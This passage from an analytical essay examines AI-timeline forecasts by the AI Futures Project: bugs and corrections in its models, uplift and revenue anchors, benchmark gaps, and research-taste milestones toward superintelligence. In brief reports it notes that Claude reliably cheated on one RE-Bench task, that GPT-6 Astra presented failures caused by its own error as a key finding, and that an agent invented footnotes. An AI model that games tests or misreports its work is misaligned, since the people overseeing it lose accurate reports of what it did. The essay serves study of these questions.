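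By August 2026 Lifland put the probability of superexponential growth at about 90%, up from 45%, mostly because he had thought further about the argument. He said that his belief in eventual acceleration hardly depends on past data. The theory implies that as AIs get better at long projects, their success rate should fall less steeply as tasks get longer, which METR could check. Lifland acknowledged that this flattening did not seem to be happening yet.

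Past results are not enough to determine the shape of the curve. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data almost equally well, but by 2030 one reached infinity and the other only a few months. The authors agreed that people can fit many different lines to the data and reach different conclusions. In November 2026, thezvi similarly wrote that in exponential forecasts, a small difference in acceleration can change the date dramatically.

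### Corrections that moved the date by 27 months

In May 2025, before titotal's critique, Lifland revised the forecasting model after another critic, Peter Johnson, suggested improvements. The changes moved the time-horizon model's median from August 2027 to February 2029. The largest change added about 13 months by making further software progress require more and more research effort. Another added about five months by delaying the start of superexponential growth in many simulated runs. Only a quarter of the runs now began with superexponential growth, and the chance of switching to it rose as the time horizon lengthened. Lifland also stopped treating the 10% reduction per doubling as certain, which added about a month.

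titotal then found a further problem by running the original version backward to see whether it reproduced the past. It implied that AI tools had once made researchers slower than they would have been with no AI at all. The cause was a bug in how the software speedup grew from 1.1 to 8.5. Halfway to the milestone, the code used the geometric mean of those two numbers:

√(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06

Lifland had meant to average only the part above 1, because a speedup of 1 means no help:

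1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87

The simulated AIs were therefore speeding up research too much, too early. Fixing this error alone made the original median nine months later. It also made the superexponential curve fit METR's past results much better and the exponential curve fit them worse. The forecasters admitted that the good fit was largely luck, since they had not tested it before publishing.

Together, the corrections moved the median with Lifland's inputs from August 2027 to November 2029, and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. This 27-month shift came from fixing the calculation, before any new evidence about AI was considered, so the original median deserved much less confidence than its month-level precision suggested. The AI Futures Project argues that a 30% chance still made 2027 worth taking seriously, which is a fair defense of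 the scenario's plausibility.

Readers had also seen a misleading graph. The curve on the AI 2027 website came from a simpler formula than the forecasting model. Each doubling in the formula was meant to be 15% faster than the last, but a bug made the curve rise too quickly in 2025. When OpenAI's new models landed near this curve, the blogger Scott Alexander, who had helped write the scenario, presented the result as support for its prediction. The authors later apologized for the bug and noted that the model's central path was lower in 2025, so the new results would have looked even more favorable beside it. They also conceded that such results mainly show how fast horizons are doubling and provide little evidence about whether the doublings are getting faster.

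### Lowering the threshold from three years to one

The group's next forecasting model, from December 2025, plots the time horizon against effective compute instead of calendar time. Effective compute is the computing power used to train an AI, multiplied by a factor for improvements in algorithms and data. If investment slows, effective compute grows more slowly and each doubling of the horizon takes longer. The model converts the horizon required for an automated coder into an amount of effective compute, then estimates when a company will have that much.

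In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut his middle estimate of the 80% horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one. The AI Futures Project attributed the cut to "the impressiveness of Opus 4.6". In the same update he shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. They cited a revised version of METR's tests, fast results from new models and further analysis of older ones. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

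Suppose the current 80% horizon is 1.5 hours and growth is exponential. Three work-years is then 12 doublings away, which takes 66 months at the old doubling time and 48 at the new one, a difference of 18 months. Lowering the threshold to one work-year removes 1.6 doublings, or about six more months, and brings the total down to about 42 months.

Kokotajlo had good reason to lower the threshold if Opus 4.6 was more useful in real work than its horizon suggested. But the same model's test result also helped shorten the estimated doubling time. If he lowered the threshold because of abilities that METR had already measured, he counted the same evidence twice. A forecaster could reduce this risk by stating in advance what an AI with a given horizon should be able to do at a company, and changing the threshold only when the AI does more or less than that.

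### Extrapolating coding uplift

By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues wanted a proxy with a clearer link to the milestone. They added two, coding uplift and revenue, and called each an anchor because it can set the capability level required for an automated coder. They gave coding uplift the most weight.

A coding uplift of 1 means that AI does not speed engineers up at all, so the forecasters extrapolate (uplift − 1), the part that AI adds. Kokotajlo's middle estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months for (uplift − 1), and an uplift of 20 when the automated coder arrives. The quantity must then grow from 1 to 19:

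5 × log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 21 months

Counting from August 2026 puts the arrival of the automated coder in May 2028. In the fuller version of the model, the doubling time can shrink as the milestone gets closer.

None of the three inputs is well measured. A METR study found that AI made developers between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast, but METR thought this too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. In an internal Anthropic survey from April 2026, employees' estimates averaged 4. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7 for all of the labor in AI research, and coding alone would presumably be higher. Changing one input at a time has these effects:

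| Inputs | Months to an automated coder |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's middle estimates | 21 |
| Uplift today of 1.04 | 44 |
| Uplift today of 1.2 | 33 |
| Uplift today of 4 | 13 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 |
| Uplift of 32 at the milestone | 25 |

The doubling time comes partly from Anthropic's surveys, in which the average uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The part above 1 grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which implies a doubling time of about two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was unusually far ahead of the company's long-term trend. Kokotajlo raised his estimate to 5 months out of respect for Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower.

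Employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them. If they exaggerate the gain by the same factor in every survey, the estimated doubling time stays correct. But if they became more enthusiastic over those seven months, part of the measured growth reflects their enthusiasm rather than a larger gain.

The forecasters think the uplift at the milestone is much less uncertain than the required time horizon. In the table, raising the uplift from 20 to 32 adds less than four months. But the definition of an automated coder requires only that the AIs alone match the people alone, which can happen at an uplift far below 20. The company in the earlier example, which produces 100 units a month without AI and 400 with it, already has an automated coder at an uplift of 4. With that value, the same calculation gives 8 months instead of 21.

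The figure of 20 comes from the larger forecasting model, which assumes a particular spread of difficulty among coding tasks. The model gives 32 in the middle case, and the forecasters lowered this to 20 because companies can also use AI on tasks that it does less efficiently than people. The threshold is more certain only if AI takes over coding roughly as the model describes.

### Extrapolating revenue

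For the revenue anchor, the forecasters estimate how the leading AI developer's revenue rises with its AI's capability. They measure capability by effective compute or by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. So far, revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the index has recently risen by about 15 points a year. The forecasters guess how much the leading developer will be earning when an automated coder first exists, then work out what capability level corresponds to that revenue and when AI should reach it.

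Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years, but the forecasters expected a slowdown and used a current rate of five to seven times a year. Suppose the milestone corresponds to 30 times today's revenue, a figure invented here for illustration. If revenue grew sixfold every year, the company would reach the milestone in about 23 months. It would take about 15 months if the milestone corresponded to 10 times today's revenue, and about 31 months if it corresponded to 100 times.

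Revenue is easier to measure than uplift, and customers who pay for AI presumably find it useful. But revenue is much less closely linked to automated coding than uplift is. A company can earn more without improving its AI, by devoting more of its computing power to customers or by raising its profit margin. It could also build an automated coder and keep it for internal use, so the milestone would arrive before the revenue. The forecasters tried to allow for some of these effects when they chose their inputs.

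### How much the agreement of three anchors shows

Kokotajlo's inputs gave nearly the same date for the automated coder whether the forecast used the time horizon, coding uplift or revenue. He had guessed the inputs without working out the results in his head, and took the agreement as some reason for more confidence. The group called the agreement a "somewhat encouraging sign" but remained very uncertain.

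Agreement between methods is strong evidence when they could easily have disagreed and do not share the same errors. The anchors use different measurements, so a flaw in METR's tests would not directly affect the revenue figures. But each anchor sets only the capability level that an automated coder requires. The same model then estimates when companies will reach that level, using the same assumptions about computing power, researchers and the speedup from AI. If investment in AI collapsed, all three dates would be too early.

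The anchors also all depend on the forecasters' judgment. Someone who already had a view about the date chose each threshold, and nobody can observe these thresholds. The group acknowledged that its members might have favored inputs that confirmed their views, although they tried to choose inputs before looking at the results. Lifland, however, saw the results of the simple uplift calculation before setting his own uplift inputs.

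The differences between the forecasters also suggest that personal judgment matters a great deal. These are their overall forecasts for the automated coder in August 2026, including those of Brendan Halstead, the third author:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | Median | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
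| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All three used the same forecasting model and the same published evidence, yet their medians span 26 months, so people using the same anchors can expect very different dates. The close agreement among Kokotajlo's anchors shows that his beliefs about horizons, uplift and revenue are consistent with one another, but it is weaker evidence that they are correct.

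A better test would have a different person set the inputs for each anchor without seeing the other results. The group could also publish what each anchor implies for the next six months and score the three predictions separately. If uplift grew as predicted while revenue grew more slowly than predicted, the forecasters would learn which anchor to trust.

According to Lifland and colleagues, the METR report behind the group's sharp revision of November 2026 estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as the historical rate, and METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. This outside estimate came from people with access to the company, so it depended less on the forecasters' own guesses. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)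 warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it. The forecasters and the measurers also overlap. Nikola Jurkovic, who set the 1.5-month threshold in 2025, co-wrote METR's later November update with Kinniment and colleagues.

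## Estimating what the tests leave out

Lifland raised the time horizon he required for a superhuman coder from six months to ten years, largely because METR's tests are easier than real projects. That one adjustment has to cover every difference between a test and a job. In a second method, benchmarks-and-gaps, Lifland and Jurkovic estimate the differences one at a time. They start from an AI that has mastered a demanding test, list what it would still lack as a company's programmer, and add up the months needed to develop each missing ability. Lifland gives this method significantly more weight than the simple extension of the time horizon.

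### RE-Bench

The test is RE-Bench, METR's set of seven AI research engineering tasks. One task is to make a small program for graphics chips run faster, and another is to train GPT-2, an old language model, to answer questions. Dan Schwarz, one of the FutureSearch forecasters, considers it a nearly perfect benchmark because the tasks are hard and realistic. A computer scores each result on a continuous scale, where 0 is the score of the starting code and 1 is the score of a good solution prepared in advance. The median score was 0.12 for people given two hours and 0.66 for people given eight.

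In early 2025 the best AI, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored about 0.6 using best-of-K, in which the AI makes many attempts and keeps the highest-scoring one. The forecasters allowed best-of-K because the people METR tested could also check their scores as they worked. They left out two of the seven tasks because an AI could succeed at one by luck, which best-of-K would reward, and Claude reliably cheated on the other.

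RE-Bench has no fixed maximum, so the forecasters chose 1.5 as the score that would count as saturating it. METR's estimates of the highest achievable score on each task average 1.67, so an AI should be able to reach 1.5. That score would beat about 95% of the human attempts, and the forecasters think it is roughly what the best human would average. They also required the AI to cost no more per task than a person.

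Lifland, Jurkovic and FutureSearch fitted an S-shaped curve to the best scores so far, and it reached 1.5 sometime in 2026. Jurkovic's 80% interval for when AI would reach that score ended in November 2026, while Lifland and FutureSearch's shared interval ran to January 2031. None of them thought an AI with this score would be a superhuman coder. They expected it to need substantial supervision on real eight-hour tasks, although it might sometimes finish several hours of work almost alone.

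### The seven gaps

Each gap ends at a milestone that includes all the earlier ones and adds something harder. The table gives the forecasters' medians, in months at the 2024 pace of AI progress. The FutureSearch column combines the estimates of two FutureSearch forecasters.

| Gap | What the AI can do once it has crossed the gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Month-long projects in small codebases, with clear instructions and automatic tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
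| Engineering complexity | Change more than 20,000 lines of code in a codebase of over 500,000 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | Work from a vague description, without tests supplied by someone else | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Handle several codebases that depend on one another | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialization | Do the exact projects that AI companies work on | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | Run 30 times as many agents as there are engineers, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
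| Other | Everything else a superhuman coder needs | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of medians | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

Companies will work on all these abilities at once, so each number covers only the time still needed after the AI has crossed the gaps above it, which is why some of the numbers are so small. The forecasters thought an AI able to handle a huge codebase from vague instructions would already have most of the skills for running several connected projects. Jurkovic gave specialization less than two weeks because companies can already adapt a model to their own tasks without much trouble.

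To estimate the time-horizon gap, Lifland guessed that an AI that had just saturated RE-Bench would have an 80% horizon of about 2.5 hours. The middle of his wide range for the required horizon is about 90 hours, which is about five doublings from 2.5. At three months per doubling, also the middle of a wide range, closing the gap would take 15 months. The full simulation gave 18 months.

For engineering complexity, Lifland equated the jump to a much larger codebase with two more doublings, which would take six months. He halved that to three months because the AI would not have to improve in other ways at the same time. FutureSearch did not trust the extrapolation. Schwarz argues that a 20,000-line change to a 500,000-line codebase is different in kind from a small one. Companies might have to create artificial examples of good large changes to train on, and FutureSearch allowed for a significant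 delay while they learned how.

### Why 43 months is too short

Each forecaster's median for the whole distance is longer than the figure in the bottom row of the table, because each gap could turn out to be very long but none can be shorter than zero.

Suppose there are only two gaps, and each is equally likely to take 1, 6 or 36 months. The median for each is 6, so the medians add up to 12. If the gaps are independent, there are nine equally likely combinations, with these totals:

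2, 7, 7, 12, 37, 37, 42, 42, 72

The median total is 37 months, three times the sum of the two gaps' medians, because a long delay in either gap is enough to make the total long.

If both gaps always take the same time, however, the only possible totals are 2, 12 and 72, so the median is 12. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that the gaps were strongly but not perfectly correlated, at 0.7, because if one of these abilities is hard to achieve, the others probably will be too. Lifland's median total is therefore above 43 months, but closer to it than if the gaps were independent.

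These estimates are in months of progress at the 2024 pace, but the forecasters expected AI to speed up research along the way. If an AI saturated RE-Bench in mid-2026, 43 months later would be January 2030. Lifland's original median with this method was December 2028, more than a year earlier, even though the median total is longer than 43 months. His May 2025 corrections moved it to March 2030. FutureSearch's median was January 2032 using the model alone, and November 2033 after its forecasters allowed for what the model omits.

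### Three estimates of the feedback-loops gap

The largest disagreement is over feedback loops. On RE-Bench an AI can check its score at any time, while a programmer at a company often has to work out what a colleague wanted and whether the result is any good.

Lifland multiplied three guesses. Taking away best-of-K and the running score would cost between 1 and 18 months of progress. This would cover only 5% to 50% of the way to tasks that are really hard to evaluate, so the full distance is 2 to 20 times as long. But an AI that can manage massive coding projects must already cope with a good deal of poor feedback, so only 10% to 50% of the distance remains. Multiplying the middle values, which are geometric means, gives

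4.2 × 6.3 × 0.22 ≈ 6 months

Lifland's notes give the second range as 2 to 10. The 10 must be a slip for 20, since 5% of the way implies a factor of 20, and the calculation produces his published interval of 0.8 to 45 months only with that figure. He had an AI model, o3-mini, do the multiplication and kept the result because it seemed roughly right.

Jurkovic estimated that best-of-K was worth 4 to 8 months of progress and made up about a third of the gap, so the whole gap was worth 12 to 24 months. Crossing the earlier gaps would cover half of that, leaving 6 to 12 months. Jurkovic still chose a median of 3 months, partly because training on easily checked tasks might carry over to others.

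Jurkovic also compared this estimate with data from METR, which had rated how messy its tasks were. On messy tasks of less than an hour, the best AI of February 2025 did only as well as a model from 15 months earlier had done on tidier tasks. On longer tasks, the lag was 7 months. If half of those 7 months were already covered, 3.5 months would remain, which is close to Jurkovic's median.

FutureSearch's 18.3-month estimate rests partly on how AI agents behaved on RE-Bench. The agents checked their scores 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts, and did well partly by adjusting settings until the score rose. FutureSearch also expected that AIs would need to remember what dozens of colleagues want, which changes over time and which nobody writes down. Schwarz adds that if a task takes a person six months, and producing or checking an example takes that long too, it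 is hard to see how a company could build an AI to do the task in much less than six months. This argument is weaker if companies can use finished projects as examples, or if skills learned on shorter tasks carry over to longer ones.

### Where the numbers come from

Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledge that they had better data for the time-horizon gap and the cost and speed gap than for the others. Those two gaps make up 59% of Lifland's total and 67% of Jurkovic's, but 35% of FutureSearch's. FutureSearch's total is 32 months longer than Lifland's, and more than 29 of those months come from engineering complexity, feedback loops and "other". The forecasters therefore disagree most where they have the least evidence. On the time horizon, where a trend exists, FutureSearch was more optimistic than Lifland.

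Even the better-supported numbers involve a lot of judgment. For cost and speed, the forecasters used data from the research group Epoch AI on how fast the price of a given level of performance falls. The median price drop was 50-fold per year, but individual trends ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold. FutureSearch expected future drops of about 10-fold per year, while Lifland thought the price of complex work might fall much faster than the median, because AIs would also learn to finish a task with less text.

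Lifland's final step shows how much the format of an estimate can matter. He widened his range from 0.2–3 years to 0.1–4 years, meaning only to express more doubt. But the model takes the geometric mean of the two ends as the median, so the change cut the median from about nine months to about seven and a half.

### Gaps that nobody listed

Critics of the whole approach argue that people are bad at knowing what a job requires. People once treated chess as a test of reasoning, and didn't see how much machines still lacked until machines had mastered it. If the same thing happens here, AI will cross the seven gaps, and programmers' work will turn out to involve something else that nobody thought to include in the forecast.

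Lifland replies that solving earlier tests was more clearly a long way from automating a programmer's job, whereas RE-Bench consists of work that AI engineers do. He accepts that chess is a warning. Critics have also asked why the list omits the ability to come up with new ideas. He answers that a superhuman coder hardly needs it. This fits the definition, which allows people to keep choosing the experiments.

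The forecasters included an item called "other" to allow for anything they forgot. Lifland and Jurkovic published no reasons for their figures, and the reasons FutureSearch published repeat what it wrote about feedback loops. Schwarz later named one candidate for this item, communication between agents. Even when people have chosen the project, a team of AIs must decide which approach to try first, divide up the work and fit the pieces together.

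An allowance of this kind can cover a few ordinary omissions, but it is much less suited to a missing ability that depends on an undiscovered method. Lifland's 80% interval for "other" runs from 1 to 30 months, and the distribution he used implies only about a 1% chance that closing this gap would take more than ten years at the 2024 pace. Nobody can track progress on the gap, because its only milestone is the superhuman coder itself. Forecasters could give the estimate a firmer basis by counting the unexpected obstacles that appeared after AI mastered earlier tests and measuring how long each one lasted.

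This problem may get worse as AI improves. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes a model that still falls well behind people at important parts of many tasks, but whose weaknesses are harder to describe because they no longer come from simple errors or made-up facts. Forecasters can't list a weakness they can't describe, so more of the estimate should move into "other".

### Test scores and real work in 2026

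Hundreds of experts helped build the tasks in GDPval, a test from OpenAI, from real work in many occupations. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on it soon after its release, yet the effect on the economy remained muted. This suggests a large gap between tests and jobs in general. It is weaker evidence of such a gap for a superhuman coder, because an AI company can start using a capable AI long before hospitals and banks do.

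Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, also gave AI agents three tasks from his own job, and they failed all three. Claude Code rebuilt an interactive website for an economic model, but many of its results were wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article that was still full of small errors after about 40 comments. ChatGPT's browser agent copied an article onto a publishing site and invented the footnotes. Ho argues that people often discover a bottleneck only when they run into it, which supports the critics of gap lists. For instance, if AI could write better podcast questions than Epoch's staff, the hard part would become asking good follow-up questions during the recording. Ho concludes that forecasts that reduce a job to one task will tend to be too early.

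Epoch AI repeated the exercise on a larger scale in the autumn. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas, from graphic design to planning research. Each of six models got roughly the information a new employee would get and had one attempt, without human help. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two best-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

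A score of 65% does not mean that AI is 65% of the way to doing the job, because the models may have met the easier requirements first. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer, and then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A person who handed in any of this work would have had to revise it. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on those that needed judgment, which fits a large feedback-loops gap. Epoch had also dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right and the staff had begun to use the model for that.

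In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The six included the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so even the best test scores did not mean a model could do the work. This supports the forecasters' decision to add further gaps after a test is saturated, but it doesn't show how many months those gaps would take to cross.

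AI's success rate on paid freelance work is also low, but it has risen fast. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 464* that the share of online freelance projects AI could complete rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026.

The strongest evidence for a shorter distance comes from very large programming tasks that are easy to check. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt describes giving AI agents two software projects that would take people 3 to 30 years. The agents seemed to complete 3 to 12 months of useful work on them, though the code was low quality. They could write their own tests and keep correcting the program until it passed, so a bad decision rarely ruined the result. In March 2026, Greenblatt estimated that the 50% time horizon for tasks of this kind that needed no new ideas was between a month and several years.

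This is close to the milestone for the time-horizon gap, which Lifland expected AI to reach about 18 months after saturating RE-Bench, but the milestone requires 80% success, and Greenblatt thinks the horizon at high reliability is much shorter. Later evidence also suggests progress on large codebases and teams of agents. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 agents for eight days and produced a working prototype of an operating system. This is evidence against Schwarz's worry about communication between agents. It is weaker evidence against FutureSearch's worry about large codebases, since the agents started from an empty folder and did not have to change half a million lines of someone else's code.

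By Greenblatt's figures, the feedback-loops gap also seems larger than Lifland and Jurkovic thought. The horizon on easily checked tasks is about 20 times as long as on METR's tests, though Greenblatt had expected 4 times. On a random selection of tasks inside AI companies, the horizon is only a third to a half as long as on METR's tests. The horizon on easily checked tasks is therefore 40 to 60 times as long as on company tasks, or between five and six doublings. At Lifland and Jurkovic's 4.5 months per doubling, company tasks are about two years behind.

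Feedback loops account for only part of those two years. Some company tasks need original ideas or expensive experiments, and the definition of a superhuman coder leaves part of that work to people. But the result is closer to FutureSearch's 18.3 months than to Lifland's 6 or Jurkovic's 3. Greenblatt also finds that judgment is improving much more slowly than the general ability to carry out tasks. Consistent with this, thezvi writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted.

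Greenblatt nevertheless nearly doubled his probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, from about 15% to just under 30%. The size of the easily checked projects surprised him, and very strong performance on them could speed up AI research even without automating it. But much of that research is hard to check. A faster version of a precisely specified experiment is easy to check, while deciding whether the company has learned anything from a costly training run usually takes judgment.

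## Milestones that lie beyond the first one

Forecasters can predict when an automated coder (AC) will arrive by extrapolating results on tests that today's AIs already take, but they have no such test for an AI that does research better than any person. The AI Futures Project therefore estimates how far the best researchers are ahead of ordinary ones and uses that gap as a unit for defining its later milestones.

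### The sequence after the automated coder

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project published definitions of four milestones beyond AC:

| Milestone | Required level |
|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Has the research taste of the best human researcher at an AI company, and can do all the coding |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | Exceeds that researcher by twice the distance between the best and the median researcher |
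| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | Matches or beats the leading human experts at nearly every kind of mental work |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Exceeds the best humans by twice the distance between the best and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would make a company's human researchers obsolete. It must match the research taste of a hypothetical present-day company whose researchers are all as skilled as its best one, using 1% of that company's computing power. The original AI 2027 forecast also required it to match 30 times as many of these researchers, each working 30 times as fast. That requirement was later dropped, so this milestone, like the coding one, became easier to reach.

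A TED-AI, given three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company, could fully automate 95% of today's remote jobs in the United States. It need not do them all at once, but it must be able to do any tenth of them with half of the country's AI computing power. People could check this one job at a time. An ASI would have to do the same jobs far better than the best person in each. The "median professional" in the ASI definition is the median person who takes the SAT, after full training for the job, so that the bar doesn't depend on how selective each profession is.

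### A unit made from human differences

The forecasters measure the distance between researchers in standard deviations. They find the percentile *p* that an AI would reach among human researchers, then use the bell curve to convert it into a number of standard deviations above the median:

s = Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. The 50th percentile gives 0, the 84th gives 1 and the 99.9th gives 3.1. A superintelligent researcher must satisfy

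s(SIAR) − s(best) = 2 × (s(best) − s(median))

The median researcher is at 0 standard deviations, and the SIAR has to be three times as far above the median as the company's best researcher. If that researcher is one in a thousand, the SIAR is at 9.3 standard deviations. On a bell curve, about one person in 140 billion billion is that far above the median, and only about 117 billion people have ever lived. Under the definition, the forecaster therefore has to imagine drawing researchers endlessly from parallel Earths.

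The unit also depends on the size of the group. If the best researcher is only one in a hundred, or 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, an SIAR needs to be about 7.0 standard deviations above it, so a smaller company would reach the milestone with a weaker AI.

The forecasters must also assume how much research a standard deviation is worth before they can predict anything from this scale. In their forecasting model, the AI Futures Model, a one-in-a-thousand researcher initially got 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. They assume that every standard deviation multiplies the value by roughly the same factor, so an SIAR at 9.3 standard deviations would get 3.7³, or about 51 times the median, while one at 7.0 would get about 19 times. A survey with only 12 responses suggested that the factor is roughly constant across the human range. Nobody has evidence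 about what happens beyond that range, although the model does include an upper limit on taste.

A measure that is still meaningful above the human range would justify extending the scale. Percentiles stop at the best person, but quantities such as time or computing power can be measured past that point. If research taste means reaching a result with less computing power, an AI that needs a fiftieth as much as the median researcher scores 50, whether or not any person could match it. Evidence that AIs in other fields kept improving at a steady pace after passing the best people would also help. The forecasters estimated how quickly AI's research taste improves from how fast AIs had crossed the human range on various metrics, which is much weaker evidence about the pace above that range than about the pace within it.

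Chess gives reason for caution about milestones set far above the best human, because its ratings come from game results and can go higher than any person's. The highest rating a person has reached is 2,882, and a typical rated tournament player is near 1,700. A rating twice that gap above the best human would be about 5,200. The strongest programs are rated about 3,600, nearly 30 years after a computer first beat the world champion in a match. The comparison is imperfect, because nearly perfect players mostly draw with one another, which holds ratings down, and ratings of people and programs are only loosely comparable. But research may have limits of its own, and a milestone at twice the human gap could lie beyond them.

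### Why research taste decides the next step

When AI does all the coding, a company still has to choose its experiments and work out what they mean. The AI Futures Model represents research effort as

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

Throughput depends on coding labor and on the computing power available for experiments. As coding labor becomes abundant, a shortage of chips increasingly delays experiments, so extra coding helps less and less. Better taste still helps because the company learns more from each experiment it runs.

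The time from AC to SAR therefore depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI's taste is when AC arrives, and how quickly it improves after that. In the model, AI replaces each human researcher as soon as its taste is better than theirs. At first it replaces only the researchers with the weakest taste, which raises the company's average taste slightly. The average rises much faster once AI chooses most of the experiments.

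After SAR, the question is whether better taste can produce further improvements faster and faster. Let *S* be software efficiency and *R* research effort. The growth rate of *S* is proportional to

R / S^β

where β describes how much harder new ideas are to find as software improves. Suppose taste rises in proportion to S^m, while coding labor and computing power stay fixed. The growth rate is then proportional to S^(m − β), so progress accelerates if *m* is greater than β. The group calls this a taste-only singularity. Each doubling of taste takes *b* times as long as the one before, where

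b = 2^(β/m − 1)

Lifland's middle values in December 2025 were 0.315 for β and 0.248 for *m*. They give a *b* of about 1.2, so each doubling takes about 20% longer than the last. The equivalent figure in the AI 2027 forecast was about 0.7, which meant rapid acceleration. In the new model, doublings got faster in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they sped up at least as much as in AI 2027. A modest increase in *m* to 0.35 would reverse the result by lowering *b* to 0.93, and taste alone could then sustain an acceleration until it approached its limits.

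### What tests of research taste have found

Until 2026 the forecasters had almost no direct measurements of AI's research taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provided some of the first. Jaffe and Sherburn, of P-Zero Research, gave AIs eight problems in AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model. The AI being tested designed experiments and interpreted the results. A separate coding agent ran the experiments and was the same for every participant, so an AI could not raise its score by programming better. Each attempt could use 40 hours on one high-end chip.

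Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and took the best human attempt as the baseline. They scored taste by the computing power it saved. If the expert needed 20 hours to reach a result and the AI needed 10, the AI scored 2. This kind of measure can continue above the human range.

The best AI, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, scored 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its attempts cost an average of $282 each, compared with $9,123 for the experts. Leading models' scores had doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, cited this result as one reason he moved his expected date for self-improving AI from 2028 to 2027.

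Taken at face value, the result would mean, roughly, that Opus 5.5 nearly has the taste of an SAR. The best of three typical researchers should be about 0.8 standard deviations above the median, which would correspond to 1.4 times the median's taste in the AI Futures Model. A score of 2.3 against that baseline is then about 3.2 times the median, not far from the model's original value of 3.7 for a company's best researcher.

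It is unlikely to have anything close to that in real research, because TasteVal covers only part of the skill. Jaffe and Sherburn gave the AIs their problems, while a company's researchers have to decide which problems are worth solving. The tasks also came with quick, reliable scores. When the testers withheld the scoring from two models on four of the tasks, the models' results fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks this could be chance. In the transcripts Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the best human experts first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any gain smaller than that. Another leading model, Fable 5.1, rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was real.

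The three-month doubling time also depends on the measure. The quality of the AIs' final results, relative to the expert's, doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no acceleration. Both trends can be true because improvement usually slows late in an attempt, so an AI that finishes slightly ahead of the expert may have passed the expert's final score many hours earlier. Forecasters will therefore see explosive growth in taste if they care about saving computing power, but steady progress if they care about better discoveries.

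Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 final submissions and found none with a component that was new to the literature. That would be a serious weakness if a superhuman researcher needs original ideas. But the human experts invented no new components either, so these tasks cannot show whether people are better at inventing them.

Other tests cover some of the judgment that TasteVal leaves out, but they rely on weaker evidence of what good research is. Anthropic built a benchmark from cases where experienced AI safety researchers agreed about which research proposals were better, so the benchmark measures agreement with experts rather than whether the research would succeed. In *TastyBench*, models predict which papers will gather citations fastest, but a paper can also be cited because its subject is fashionable.

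When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model, the probability of a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that AI's taste improves as fast in large-scale research as it does on their small tasks. Lifland had reacted more cautiously to their early results in August, when he raised his estimate for the speed of that improvement by about a tenth.

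### From research skill to general ability

The AI Futures Model simulates AI research in some detail, but it does not simulate law, accounting or management. To estimate when TED-AI will arrive, a forecaster guesses how much better than an SAR an AI must be at research before it also matches the top experts in everything else. The forecaster states this guess in the same human units, as a multiple of the gap between the median and the best researcher. The AI Futures Project calls this translation "very rough".

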